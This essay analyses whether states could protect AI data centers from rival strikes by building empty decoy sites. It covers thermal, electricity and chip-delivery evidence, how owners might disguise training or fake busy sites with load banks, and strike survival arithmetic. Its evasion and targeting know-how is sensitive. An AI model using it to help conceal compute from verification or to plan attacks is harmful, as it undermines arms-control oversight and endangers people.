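If working data centers warmed the land for miles around, even coarse satellite data might reveal them. Researchers led by Andrea Marinoni of the University of Cambridge reported in 2026 that data centers raise surrounding land temperatures by 2 degrees on average and sometimes by 9. The Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, observes that the researchers implicitly attribute the warming to waste heat.

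Critics dispute this. The writer Andy Masley thinks that the warming almost certainly comes from the surface of the building, and that a large store would have the same effect. Fortune (2026) reports that independent researchers attributed much of the warming to putting any building on open, green land.

Arithmetic supports the critics. According to the study, the effect is measurable up to 10 kilometers away. Spread over a circle of that radius, the heat from a 100-megawatt site comes to 0.3 watts per square meter, while sunlight at ground level averages roughly 200 watts per square meter over a day and night. A one-gigawatt site would add only about 3 watts per square meter. Replacing a field with a pale roof and several acres of asphalt can change the temperature of that spot much more.

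To separate the two causes, someone would have to compare a finished building before and after its computers were switched on, or compare it with a similar building that stayed empty. If the critics are right, a powered shell warms its surroundings about as much as a filled site does, and land temperature maps can't distinguish them. Air temperature may be a better sign. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that researchers in Phoenix found air up to 2 degrees warmer near a large data center, with effects up to half a kilometer away. Someone with a thermometer would need to be downwind and quite close, but could take the reading from a public road.

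### Electricity records

Utilities measure how much power each large customer uses, usually for billing. Koopmanschap and Barten consider these records a weak way to search for secret data centers, because many other customers also draw large, steady loads. Their examples include smelters, chip factories, paper mills and bitcoin mines. The United States had 137 identified bitcoin mines, with a combined capacity of about 10 gigawatts.

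Telling filled data centers from unfilled ones is a much easier problem, because the rival already knows where the buildings are and what they were built for. It only has to learn which ones are drawing power. One month's electricity bill would be enough to tell, provided the owner was not wasting power to mislead. A treaty inspector could ask the utility for the bill, but a hostile state would have to steal it or find someone at the utility willing to help.

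Utilities sometimes publish how much power a data center receives. In May 2025, Memphis's utility announced that xAI was receiving 150 megawatts and had asked for another 150. Announcements like this help residents judge how a data center will affect their grid, but a state would have to stop them if it wanted to hide from a rival which sites were working.

Faults on the grid can also reveal which data centers are using power. In July 2024, a fault on a transmission line in Northern Virginia caused data centers to drop about 1,500 megawatts of load within seconds. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) puts the number of affected substations at roughly 25 to 30. An empty data center would have had no load to drop, so the grid operator's records of such an event are a partial list of working sites.

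### The rhythm of AI training

Electricity use also has a pattern from second to second. Training a large model takes thousands of chips, which each work on part of a calculation, pause to exchange results, and then start again together. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on power supplies for training, reports that an Nvidia H100 cuts its power use by 80 percent almost instantly when it pauses. Fifty thousand of these chips draw about 35 megawatts, so their demand can fall by about 28 megawatts and recover within milliseconds.

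*Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes several forms of these swings: brief dips while chips synchronize, bursts of computing separated by short idle periods, and a longer square wave. Faster ripples, at 5 to 30 cycles per second, can occur within the busy phases. Larger jumps happen when a training run starts, fails, or stops to save its progress. According to *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), the load can then change by tens or hundreds of megawatts per second, and an official at the body that oversees grid reliability in Texas has compared the pattern to that of steel mills.

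Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether a meter on a data center's incoming power supply could detect training without the owner's cooperation. In their model, a training run's power draw repeats a cycle about once a second, at a rate that drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down. Inference, which means running a trained model for customers, has no such cycle because requests arrive and finish at different times. They looked for the cycle using a sonar technique that tracks a tone of changing frequency through noise. In simulations with a meter that took at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs and wrongly flagged 1 percent of inference workloads.

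The researchers then simulated eight ways an owner might disguise training. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle defeated the detector on five-minute recordings, hiding up to 73 percent of them. Over a whole day, the detector still caught at least 87 percent of the disguised runs. In small experiments, training with this disguise also took 93 to 267 percent more computing to reach the same result.

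A rival could make only limited use of this method. All the power data came from a simulation and, more importantly, the meter has to be on the facility's own supply. An inspector could install one there under an agreement, but a spy would have trouble doing so. Other methods that Kimpson and colleagues cite, such as clamping a probe around a chip's power cable, require even closer access.

Some data center oscillations reach the wider grid, where operators can detect them from farther away. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* reports, without giving a cause, that data centers served by Dominion, the main utility in Northern Virginia, produced a sustained oscillation at 14.7 to 14.8 cycles per second in 2022 and 2023. A foreign observer would still need to trace such an oscillation to one building among many.

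The swings may also become harder to see, because grid operators want to get rid of them. *EasyRider* reports that authorities have rejected some new data centers over the instability that training can cause. It proposes adding energy storage to each rack, so that an 80 percent drop in power inside the building reaches the grid as a gradual change over tens of seconds. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) studies a similar approach with a combination of storage devices.

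Filling a half-second, 80-megawatt dip in power use takes only 11 kilowatt-hours, a fraction of an electric car battery's capacity, although the equipment must deliver it very quickly. An owner could therefore fill these dips for reasons unrelated to deception and remove one of the clearest signs of training, but the average load would stay the same.

### What an unfilled site would have to reproduce

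How much an owner needs to imitate depends on what the rival can observe. The table compares three kinds of unfilled site with a filled site that is training a model and has no equipment to smooth its power draw.

| Sign of a working site | Decoy with dummy cooling units | Powered shell, switched off | Powered shell with heaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling units in an ordinary image | Present, if the copies are good | Present | Present |
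| Warm cooling units in a thermal image | Absent | Absent | Present |
| Warm transformers | Absent | Faint | Present |
| High average power use | Absent | Absent | Present |
| Swings as chips pause together | Absent | Absent | Only if the heaters imitate them |

A powered shell that gives off no heat fools only an observer who relies on ordinary images. To pass a thermal inspection, it needs a source of heat, such as the load banks that engineers use to test new data centers. Because of those tests, even a normal new data center draws power and gives off heat for a time before it contains any chips. A rival that sees a site warm up for the first time cannot be sure whether its owner has installed chips or is only testing.

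Load banks are better simulators than the heat and noise generators planned for the MX, because they produce the same heat as chips, and at a surplus site that heat goes through the same pipes and chillers. The cooling plant would automatically work harder on hot days and use more water in summer. But in a liquid-cooled building, the load banks would have to warm the coolant loop, because heating only the air would leave most of the cooling plant idle.

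Heating a decoy to look like a working data center takes real power, which costs about $59 million a year for a 100-megawatt site. A heater gives off only as much power as it draws. The owner could heat one hall out of ten for a tenth of the cost, but the site would then look like a data center with one hall in use, and a rival short of weapons would strike warmer sites first.

A decoy might need far less than 100 megawatts to look busy in thermal images alone. A camera in orbit records how warm a surface is, not how much air is passing over it, so small heaters inside dummy cooling units could perhaps be enough. Armies already use heated decoys of tanks and aircraft. The trick would fail against anyone who saw the electricity records or noticed that no hot air was rising from the fans.

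A convincing load also has to vary. Real data centers run below capacity on average, which Epoch AI attributes to idle time and maintenance, so heaters running at exactly 100 percent for months would look wrong on a utility's records. Demand for inference follows customers' waking hours, while a training run may draw nearly the same average power for weeks and then stop. An owner could probably copy either pattern, hour by hour, from a working site.

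Copying the one-second rhythm of training would take more effort, but a determined owner might manage it. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their detector responds to a repeating schedule, whatever its cause, so other equipment with a similar cycle also sets it off. Heaters switched on and off in the right pattern might too. The owner may not need to copy the rhythm, because a steady load could also come from a training site with energy storage. The absence of swings therefore does not prove that a building is empty.

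Bitcoin mining machines could replace heaters at a lower net cost, and SatVu's image of Rockdale shows how they would look from orbit. They are real computers with cooling systems, so there is no obvious way to tell them from AI chips in a thermal image. Their power draw should lack the regular swings of AI training because they don't have to pause in unison, but only someone metering the site's electricity supply could detect the difference.

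### Making a filled site look idle

The owner could instead try to make its filled sites look as cold as its empty ones. This would avoid using power at twenty empty buildings, but the filled sites would still have to release the heat from their chips.

Water is the most plausible place to hide a data center's heat. Teague and colleagues considered an underwater data center that releases 150 to 200 megawatts of heat on the seabed. At the depth of existing underwater sites, about 35 meters, any current faster than roughly 0.17 meters per second would spread the heat so widely that the surface would warm by less than its natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5 degrees. In calm water, 150 megawatts would warm the surface by about 0.7 degrees, or 2.4 in summer, when the layers mix less. But they think such sites are unlikely to be chosen for training, because the chips and network links need constant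 repairs by hand.

A data center on the coast might send its heat out to sea through a pipe, but its transformers would still be warm and its electricity use would still be high. An observer might also wonder why a large building with a substation had no working chillers. Where a site uses river water, the discharge can harm fish, and the Clean Water Act regulates such discharges in the United States.

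Switching off the chips removes the heat and the power use, but it also stops their work. At rents estimated by the analyst Dylan Patel, an idle 100-megawatt site loses about $3 million to $4 million a day, while heating an empty site of the same size costs about $160,000 a day. An owner might be able to afford a short shutdown in a crisis or a pause while a known satellite passes overhead, but the utility would still have records of the site's earlier power use.

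A shutdown also comes too late if the rival has already been watching. Chips that ran last month are probably still in the same building, and one clear night image from then would identify it even if the roof is cold now. The owner would have to move the chips to make that image out of date.

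## Tracing chips, network links and staff, and whether chips can be moved

An owner can use load banks to make an empty data center use as much power and give off as much heat as a full one. But for a full one, people also had to buy, deliver and install the chips, and technicians have to keep repairing them. A rival that distrusts its thermal images can look for evidence of this work.

### Chip sales and deliveries

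Only a few companies make AI chips, so outsiders can estimate how many exist and who bought them. In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten reported a world total of 20.2 million, of which Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million, or 78 percent, to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million were in China and 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace all but about a million of the 4.5 million.

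Epoch AI estimates how many chips each buyer has, without following them by serial number. It starts with the manufacturers' sales and divides them among buyers, using Nvidia's remarks about its customers, analysts' estimates and the buyers' capital spending. For example, it raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025 from about 11 to 13 percent because Meta's capital spending had grown so much. For xAI, it infers the number of chips from the operating capacity of the company's data centers. If xAI left a finished building empty, this method could count chips that the company did not have.

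Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so a rival has few buyers to watch. But each company has many sites, so knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI has traced only about 15 percent of the world's AI chips to specific buildings. The ownership data also do not show who uses the chips, and most leading AI developers rent theirs, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

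Chip manufacturers' customer records would narrow the search much further. In the essay *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the forecasting group AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips if they agreed to share these records. A hostile state without such a deal would have to steal them.

A rival that doesn't know where a country's chips are can still use their total number to limit how many sites could be full. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. (An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.) China had obtained roughly another 1.2 million by legal purchase or domestic production, for a total of 1.5 to 2.8 million. A 100-megawatt site holds about 100,000 H100s, so all of China's chips together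 would have filled only 15 to 28 such sites. If China had built 60 powered shells of that size, a rival would have known that at least 32 were empty, though not which ones. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the same total computing capacity would fill fewer buildings.

Deliveries can show which sites hold chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, describes his company's rack-sized servers as "nearly two tons", according to Quartz. At 100 kilowatts or more per rack, a 100-megawatt site needs up to 1,000 racks, or about 100 truckloads at 20 tons per truck. An empty site needs none of these deliveries, but the owner can easily send it trucks full of weighted crates, much as the MX transporter would have stopped at every shelter in its cluster.

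The paperwork is harder to keep consistent, because the buyer, the seller and two customs services each have a copy. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with large-scale smuggling. Smugglers seem to have diverted servers despite their weight, which Huang cited to argue that nobody was diverting them.

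Two smuggling investigations show how a building can contain fewer chips than the records suggest. The Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 when it cataloged the equipment at Megaspeed's sites. American prosecutors also allege that people connected with the server maker Supermicro shipped servers to China and left dummies in their place. They allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number labels onto the dummies, which then passed both a company check and a US government audit (Fortune, 2026).

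If the allegation is true, somebody has already built fake AI servers convincing enough to fool inspectors in the same room. The fakes would probably be exposed if the inspectors switched them on. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart warn that basic serial numbers are easy to defeat and suggest giving each chip a secret key to prove its identity.

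### Fiber between sites

A working data center needs a fast connection to the outside world, though how fast depends on what it is used for. Answering customers' questions in text takes little bandwidth, but training one model across several sites takes much more because the chips have to keep exchanging results. Scher and Thiergart propose using this difference in a treaty. Inspectors could restrict the connections of, say, each group of 128 chips so that the group could serve customers but could not usefully join a large training run.

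Fiber is probably the weakest of these clues for a rival watching from outside. Laying the same cable to every site costs the owner very little compared with the $1.2 billion cost of a 100-megawatt powered shell. Fiber links normally keep sending pulses of light even when they carry no data. The owner can also fill an encrypted link with random data so that the site looks busy to someone measuring the traffic.

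Response times are harder to fake. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to find the rough location of a cooperating owner's chips by sending them signals from several known places and timing the replies. A rival might do something similar by renting chips from a cloud company. Light travels about 200 kilometers through fiber in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives a millisecond after the signal was sent comes from at most about 100 kilometers away. The owner can delay replies to make the chips seem farther away, but cannot make them seem closer. Timing might reveal which city has working chips, but not which of two neighboring buildings holds them.

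### Permits and company filings

Building permits describe the building and its machinery, which are the same at a surplus site as at a filled one. 404 Media reports that Epoch AI used land-use maps, permits for gas turbines and images of cooling equipment to study Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio, which it lists at 691 megawatts. That evidence would not distinguish a full site from an empty one with the same equipment.

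Owners' statements are more revealing. Epoch AI relied partly on Elon Musk's posts to conclude that 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips were running at xAI's Colossus 2. But an owner could post the same thing about an empty building to mislead a rival. The Federation of American Scientists recommends satellite images as an independent check on permits and company publications.

Company accounts usually give company-wide totals, but even these could reveal a program of surplus sites. At Epoch AI's prices, a company that fills all its buildings spends about $2.20 on chips and networks for every dollar on powered shells. A company with two empty sites for every full one would spend only 72 cents. Leasing can hide this difference. Oracle says the vast majority of its capital spending goes to computing equipment because it leases its data centers, so the cost of any empty ones would appear in a landlord's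 accounts.

Some records cover a single site. Where a local government taxes computer equipment, for example, its records would show almost nothing to tax at an empty building. Scher and Thiergart suggest an official registry that could include data centers without AI chips, since owners might install some later. They mention 1 megawatt of power consumption as one possible threshold for inclusion, but this would miss a surplus site that its owner had left switched off.

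### Staff, spies and leaks

Every powered shell needs guards, electricians and people to maintain the cooling plant. A filled site also needs technicians to replace failed chips and cables, and a regular supply of spare parts. An owner could pay 100 people to act as technicians at an empty site. At $150,000 each, they would cost $15 million a year, about a quarter of the cost of heating a 100-megawatt site convincingly. But all of them would know the racks were missing, so making the decoy more convincing would also increase the number of people who could expose it.

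*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts the people AI companies have publicly credited with building their models. OpenAI listed 287 for GPT-4, Meta 529 for Llama 3 and Google DeepMind 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out the people who build and maintain data centers. A researcher on one of the lists could reveal that a training run was happening but might not know which building it was in. Someone looking for chips would do better to recruit data center operators, cooling technicians or hardware vendors, all of whom *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists as potential sources.

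A purchasing manager, or a hacker who reads the company's inventory database, can reveal every site, while a technician can usually reveal only one. The chip supplier may also know where the sites are. A smuggler's $120 million order for 2,400 Nvidia chips was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia's staff, according to Epoch AI, and the hardware for a 100-megawatt site costs more than twenty times as much.

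Background checks reduce the risk of leaks but don't eliminate it. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes insiders as the leakiest part of a secret project. The Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, and the FBI investigated each of them, but Soviet spies still got in. Hiding the contents of thirty data centers would involve far fewer people, though they might have to keep the secret for decades.

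*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published by the CIA, argues that AI will make technical intelligence cheap but flood the world with disinformation and noise, so agencies will need human agents more. That seems plausible for data centers, because a heater that fools a thermal camera will not fool someone who walks past it every day. The owner's counterintelligence service could respond by sending the rival false informants.

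A rival learns most when its sources are independent. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify an AI agreement, including whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence, and argue that trying to evade one may expose a cheater to another. For example, satellites might miss a data center on the seabed, but its owner might have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build it, and an employee could reveal it. Heating an empty site carries a similar risk, because the supplier would notice that a customer had bought 100 megawatts of test heaters and never returned them.

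Sources that seem separate can share the same error. If one analyst estimates the size of a data center from its chillers, and another estimates how many chips the company has from the size of its data centers, the second estimate doesn't independently confirm the first. Most of the six methods also depend on the owner's cooperation, so a hostile rival would have to rely mainly on its intelligence agencies, with help from satellite images and suppliers' documents.

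### Moving the racks

Even the best of this evidence shows only where the chips were when someone collected it. The Air Force could have moved all its MX missiles in about nine hours, which would have made old evidence of their locations useless.

Moving a large AI cluster would take weeks. Nvidia said in 2024 that xAI had begun training at its first Colossus data center 19 days after the first rack arrived. That is close to a best case, because the equipment was new and the manufacturer helped. A crew moving an existing cluster would first have to shut it down, drain the coolant and disconnect thousands of cables. After reconnecting everything, the crew would have to find the parts that had failed on the way. Dismantling and transporting the cluster might take about two weeks, and installing and testing it two to six, for a rough total of four to eight weeks.

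| Moving a 100-megawatt cluster | Rough estimate |
|---|---|
| Racks | Up to 1,000 |
| Weight | Up to 2,000 tons, plus cables and network equipment |
| Truckloads | About 100 |
| Value of each truckload | About $26 million |
| Time out of service | 4–8 weeks |
| Rent lost | $80–220 million |

The last row uses the earlier estimate that an idle 100-megawatt site loses $3 million to $4 million a day. Moving the chips twice a year, as the Air Force planned for the MX, would keep them out of service 15 to 31 percent of the time. The owner could move one hall at a time and keep the others running, but a large training run might not fit in the remaining halls, and the rival would have longer to watch the trucks.

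Faking the same traffic at the other sites would be cheap by comparison. If the owner had 30 sites and sent 100 trucks to each, the 3,000 trips would cost $9 million at $3,000 apiece. For the MX, the main expense was building thousands of places to hide the missiles. Data centers would have another large expense, because chips can't do any work while they are being moved.

Owners replace AI chips every few years anyway, which gives them a much cheaper way to change sites. The owner can install the new chips in a surplus site while the old ones keep running, then empty the old building and keep it as the next surplus site. This would make a rival's information about which site is in use out of date without stopping any work, but the owner could do it only when it buys new chips.

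### Containerized data centers

Some manufacturers sell small data centers built into shipping containers, which would be easier to move. The 100-kilowatt container that Koopmanschap and Barten describe would hold about 100 H100-equivalents. The owner could truck the container away without taking the racks apart, so a move might take days instead of weeks. A 100-megawatt site would need 1,000 such containers, though it should need fewer if they held denser, liquid-cooled racks.

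Housing the chips in containers would make the costs more like those of the MX, whose canister carried its support equipment from shelter to shelter. If the cooling equipment moves with the chips, an empty site needs little more than a concrete pad, a fiber connection and a power supply. At Epoch AI's prices, power equipment costs about $5 million per megawatt, so each empty site would add about 13 percent to the cost of a filled one, instead of 32 percent. The owner would also need dummy containers, which could be steel boxes with fans and heaters.

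These containers suit small clusters better than one large one, because a large training run needs fast links among all its chips, and connecting 1,000 containers would require many cables. If the owner spread the containers across the country, each would be a small target that looked like ordinary industrial equipment, and the owner might have little need for empty copies.

### Moving the computation instead

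A company can move work between filled sites far faster than it can move chips. The saved state of a training run for a trillion-parameter model might occupy 14 terabytes, if each parameter needs 14 bytes. A link carrying 400 gigabits a second would transfer it in about five minutes. The training data takes longer to send, but the company can store copies at both sites in advance.

This would prevent a rival from knowing which site to hit to interrupt a particular run, but the chips would stay where they were. The destination also needs enough free chips to take over the work. Keeping a filled 100-megawatt site in reserve costs $3.8 billion, about three times as much as a surplus site.

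The owner could also spread a training run across many sites. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, examines whether developers could avoid regulation by training leading models on scattered hardware instead of in one large data center. Scher and Thiergart expect advances in such methods to let many data centers act as one, and they consider sites with as few as 5,000 chips. If this works well, an attack on one site would slow the run instead of ending it. The case for surplus sites would also be weaker, because they are most useful to an owner that has to keep its chips in a few large places.

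### Open and closed states

American companies would find it hard to keep their filled sites secret, because they advertise them to investors and customers, and local newspapers and residents follow the construction. Still, 404 Media reports that AI companies sometimes keep secret which data centers they rent, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it may miss obscure sites smaller than 100 megawatts. The government could order companies to disclose less, but rivals would still know about the sites the companies have already described.

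A state that controls construction, utilities and the press has an obvious advantage. It could tell officials to publish no permits or electricity figures, and close the roads around a site. Even so, outsiders have learned a good deal about China's AI industry:

- Strider's *China’s AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) describes a national network of more than 250 AI data centers.
- Quartz reports plans to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips at about three dozen sites in the western deserts, or roughly 3,200 chips per site.
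- The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related purchasing documents that the Chinese military itself published over three years. It concludes that the military is acquiring advanced American chips.
- Reporters from The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors of smuggled chips in 2024 and contacted 25 of them. Selling the chips is legal inside China, so the distributors advertise.

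Much of this information became public because buyers and sellers needed to find each other. China could probably exempt a dozen military sites from ordinary purchasing and publicity much more easily than it could silence the whole industry. It could also fill those sites with Chinese chips. Epoch AI assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers as a group and doesn't estimate how many each customer has.

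States that import their chips depend on their suppliers to keep the chips' locations secret. The United Arab Emirates might be able to hide from Iran which of its buildings contain Nvidia chips, but hiding this from the United States would be much harder.

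## How much protection survives partial knowledge

A rival with thermal images, shipping records and informants' reports will seldom be certain which data centers hold chips, but it will usually do better than random guessing. A simple calculation with hypothetical numbers shows how much protection the owner still has.

### Strikes without information

Suppose a state has N similar sites, k of them filled, and a rival can destroy S sites in a single attack. If the rival picks its targets at random, each site survives with probability 1 − S/N. The average number of filled sites left is therefore:

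k × (1 − S/N)

If 5 of 20 sites are filled and an attacker destroys 10 sites at random, 2.5 filled sites survive on average. Soule and Davison describe the same case for the MX, where half the missiles would survive on average if there were twice as many shelters as the Soviet Union could destroy.

Without the 15 unfilled sites, the rival would destroy all five filled ones and have five weapons left over. At Epoch AI's prices, 15 powered shells of 100 megawatts each cost $18 billion, while the 2.5 filled sites they save cost $9.5 billion to build. Half the shells would also survive, but the purchase is hard to justify unless the owner could not replace its chips in time or wanted the extra buildings anyway.

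### One imperfect test

Suppose the rival has a thermal satellite that flags 90 percent of filled sites and 10 percent of unfilled ones. It might miss a filled site because the chips were off that night, and flag an unfilled one because engineers were testing the cooling.

On average the satellite flags six sites, of which 4.5 are filled. The rival strikes all six and uses its other four weapons on random sites among the 14 unflagged ones. Those contain half a filled site on average, and the four strikes miss ten of the 14, so an average of about 0.36 filled sites survive. No filled site survives in roughly 70 percent of such attacks, compared with less than 2 percent without the satellite.

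Much worse tests also do a lot of damage.

| Filled sites flagged | Unfilled sites flagged | Filled sites that survive, on average |
|---|---|---|
| No test | No test | 2.50 |
| 60% | 40% | 1.82 |
| 70% | 30% | 1.25 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.77 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.36 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.03 |

A test that is right only 70 percent of the time halves the number of survivors. The owner can lose most of the protection it paid for even if its secret is only partly exposed.

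The owner could respond by building more unfilled sites. To get back to 2.5 survivors against the 90 percent test, it would need 135 of them instead of 15, at a cost of $162 billion. The satellite would then flag 13.5 unfilled sites and 4.5 filled ones. Ten strikes on those 18 sites would leave two filled ones, and adding the half a site that the satellite missed gives 2.5.

Heating the existing shells is far cheaper. If heaters made the satellite flag all 15 unfilled sites as often as filled ones, the test would be useless and 2.5 filled sites would again survive. The electricity would cost about $885 million a year. Heating only five shells, for about $295 million a year, would add almost no protection. The satellite would flag ten sites, the rival could hit all ten, and on average only half a filled site would survive. As with the MX shelters, the spending starts to add much protection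 only when there are more convincing targets than weapons.

### Combining two tests

The effect of several tests is easiest to follow in odds. Before any test, the odds that a given site is filled are 5 to 15, or 1 to 3. The satellite flags filled sites nine times as often as unfilled ones, so a positive result multiplies the odds by nine, to 3 to 1, a probability of 75 percent. If a second, independent test of the same quality is also positive, the odds rise to 27 to 1, or 96 percent. A negative result divides the odds by nine, so one positive and one negative result return them to 1 to 3.

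If the rival applied both tests to all 20 sites and struck the likeliest ones first, about 0.04 filled sites would survive on average.

Multiplying the odds this way is correct only if the two tests make mistakes for unrelated reasons. Tests of heat and electricity use make related mistakes, because a load bank uses electricity and gives off heat, while a filled site with its chips switched off does little of either. Suppose that eight of every ten false alarms from the satellite come from load banks and the other two from errors in reading the image. Electricity records would correct the two errors but confirm the other eight false alarms. For a site that both tests flag, the odds would be only 3.75 to 1, up from 3 to 1, even if the records never missed a filled site. A rival that multiplied by nine again would wrongly put the odds at 27 to 1.

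Thermal images are better combined with records and informants, because heaters can fake the heat of a working data center but don't change the records of chip deliveries. Koopmanschap and Barten make a similar distinction, separating detection methods that use sales records, public documents and human sources from those that use physical traces. Both kinds of evidence can still fail together if the same deception program installs the heaters and forges the delivery records.

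In *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, Bracken (2020) expects the biggest gains in finding moving targets to come from combining many sources, such as drone video, satellites, hacked computers and insiders, and doubts that any one technology will be enough. The arithmetic supports his view if the sources are independent.

### The risk of having few filled sites

Because the MX force had hundreds of missiles, chance would barely have changed the share that survived. Chance matters more if an owner fills only two of 20 data center sites. An attacker that doesn't know which ones are filled and strikes ten sites at random would destroy one of the two on average, but it would have a 24 percent chance of destroying both and a 24 percent chance of missing both.

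Dividing the same chips among four smaller sites, still out of 20 in total, lowers the chance of total loss to about 4 percent. The average share that survives stays at half. An owner more worried about the worst case than the average therefore has a reason to spread out its chips as well as hide them.

A leader who must stop a rival's AI project with only ten weapons and no information has at most a one-in-four chance of destroying both sites. Those odds might discourage a strike meant to be decisive, but probably not one meant to cause delay.

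### When the work needs several sites

Each MX that survived could have launched its ten warheads regardless of what happened to the others. Data centers that answer customers' questions can likewise keep working when others are destroyed. But a training run spread over several sites may stop when it loses one. *PowerScale* (2026), a paper on training across distant data centers, explains that in the usual method a round cannot finish until every site has sent its results. Google used synchronized training across several sites for its Gemini models, according to *Multicluster training*.

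An average of 2.5 surviving sites does not help much if a run needs all five filled sites. Ten random strikes miss all five only 1.6 percent of the time, and three have a 60 percent chance of hitting at least one. The table shows how strongly the protection depends on the number of sites the work needs.

| Filled sites the work needs, out of 5 | Chance that enough survive 10 random strikes | Chance after the 90 percent test |
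|---|---|---|
| All 5 | 1.6% | Under 0.1% |
| 4 | 15% | Under 0.1% |
| 3 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 85% | 4% |
| 1 | 98% | 30% |

The owner could instead put all its chips in one large site. Among 20 sites of that size, it would have an even chance of escaping ten random strikes. But each empty shell would have to be five times as big, so the $18 billion that bought 15 small shells would buy only three large ones. If one strike could still destroy one site, the rival would have more than enough weapons to destroy the real site and all three shells.

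If a training run loses a site, the owner can restart it from a saved copy on the remaining chips. With half the chips, it would take roughly twice as long. Newer training methods are designed to avoid the restart. In one, called DiLoCo, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups combine their changes, though the ordinary version must still wait for every group.

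*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, removes that wait. Each group reports to a central synchronizer, which proceeds with whichever groups have reported. In most experiments, it needed only one. The researchers simulated a system of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, which meant more than one failure a minute across the system. With eight groups, the system spent 88 percent of its time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for a conventional system that shrinks to exclude broken hardware. The two systems' models performed about equally well. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, adds that Google used the method to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

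Those simulated failures were scattered and the broken chips came back, whereas a missile strike might remove half the system for good. A smaller experiment is closer to that case. In *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026) trained one model on supercomputers in the Netherlands, Finland and the United States, up to 7,400 kilometers apart. Sites dropped out four times in about 24 hours. Each time, the system lost only the site's work on its current batch of data, and it reassigned that batch. After the Finnish and American machines had left, the Dutch one continued training alone.

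The model predicted text less well than one trained in one place, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 34.7 compared with 28.2. It also had only 0.6 billion parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a leading model. Google's results suggest that the loss of quality is avoidable, but nobody has published a test in which a leading model loses half its sites partway through training.

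If such methods work at full scale, losing half the chips roughly halves the speed of the run, and the average number of survivors is again a fair measure of protection. Both systems still depend on a central coordinator, and a rival that destroyed it could halt the run for a time. However, the coordinator needs no AI chips, so the owner could host it in an ordinary data center and keep a spare elsewhere.

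### Attacks that do not fit the calculation

The calculation assumes that one strike destroys one site, but a large campus has several buildings and may need several weapons. If destroying each site took four weapons, ten weapons would destroy only 2.5 sites. A rival choosing at random would destroy about 0.6 filled sites, and one using the 90 percent test about 1.9. Knowing which sites are filled helps an attacker most when it is short of weapons. An attacker with enough weapons for every site doesn't need to know, and the extra drones would cost it far less than the surplus sites cost the owner.

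If the attacker targets the power supply instead, the number of buildings matters less than the number of power connections. If the 20 sites shared ten substations, with two sites on each, ten strikes could black out all of them even if the attacker didn't know which sites held chips.

Backup sites can fail together when an enemy chooses the targets. Tom's Hardware reports that the March drone strikes took two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region offline at the same time.

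Empty sites add no protection against sabotage and cyberattacks, which depend on access rather than location, so N shrinks to k. A hacker inside the software that manages a company's chips sees only the filled sites. Bracken lists turncoats, saboteurs and IT staff among the people who could cripple a missile force from inside. He cites reports that an employee working for a foreign intelligence service planted the Stuxnet virus, which infected the controls of Iran's uranium centrifuges. Training that survives the loss of a site gives little protection against sabotage, since a saboteur at one site could feed corrupted results into the model that all the sites share.

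### Evidence from submarines and mobile missiles

The 90 percent test is hypothetical, but history gives some idea of how well states find what their rivals hide. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) argues that the United States could find Soviet nuclear weapons much more reliably than most scholars believed.

Their earliest example concerns fixed targets. In the 1950s the Air Force was building target lists from interviews with more than 300,000 people who had returned from the Soviet Union, including prisoners of war. Many analysts at RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force, thought at the time that Soviet secrecy made it impossible to locate the country's bomber bases. From 1960, satellites photographed the whole country.

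The US Navy could track Soviet submarines, even though submarines were supposed to be much harder to find. Sound travels extremely far through one deep layer of the ocean, and the Navy laid underwater microphones that could pick up a submarine hundreds of miles away. The microphones gave only a rough position, so aircraft and quiet American submarines then closed in. Early Soviet missile submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to get within range of the United States, so the Navy knew where to wait. American submarines followed them so closely that there were at least three collisions in 1970.

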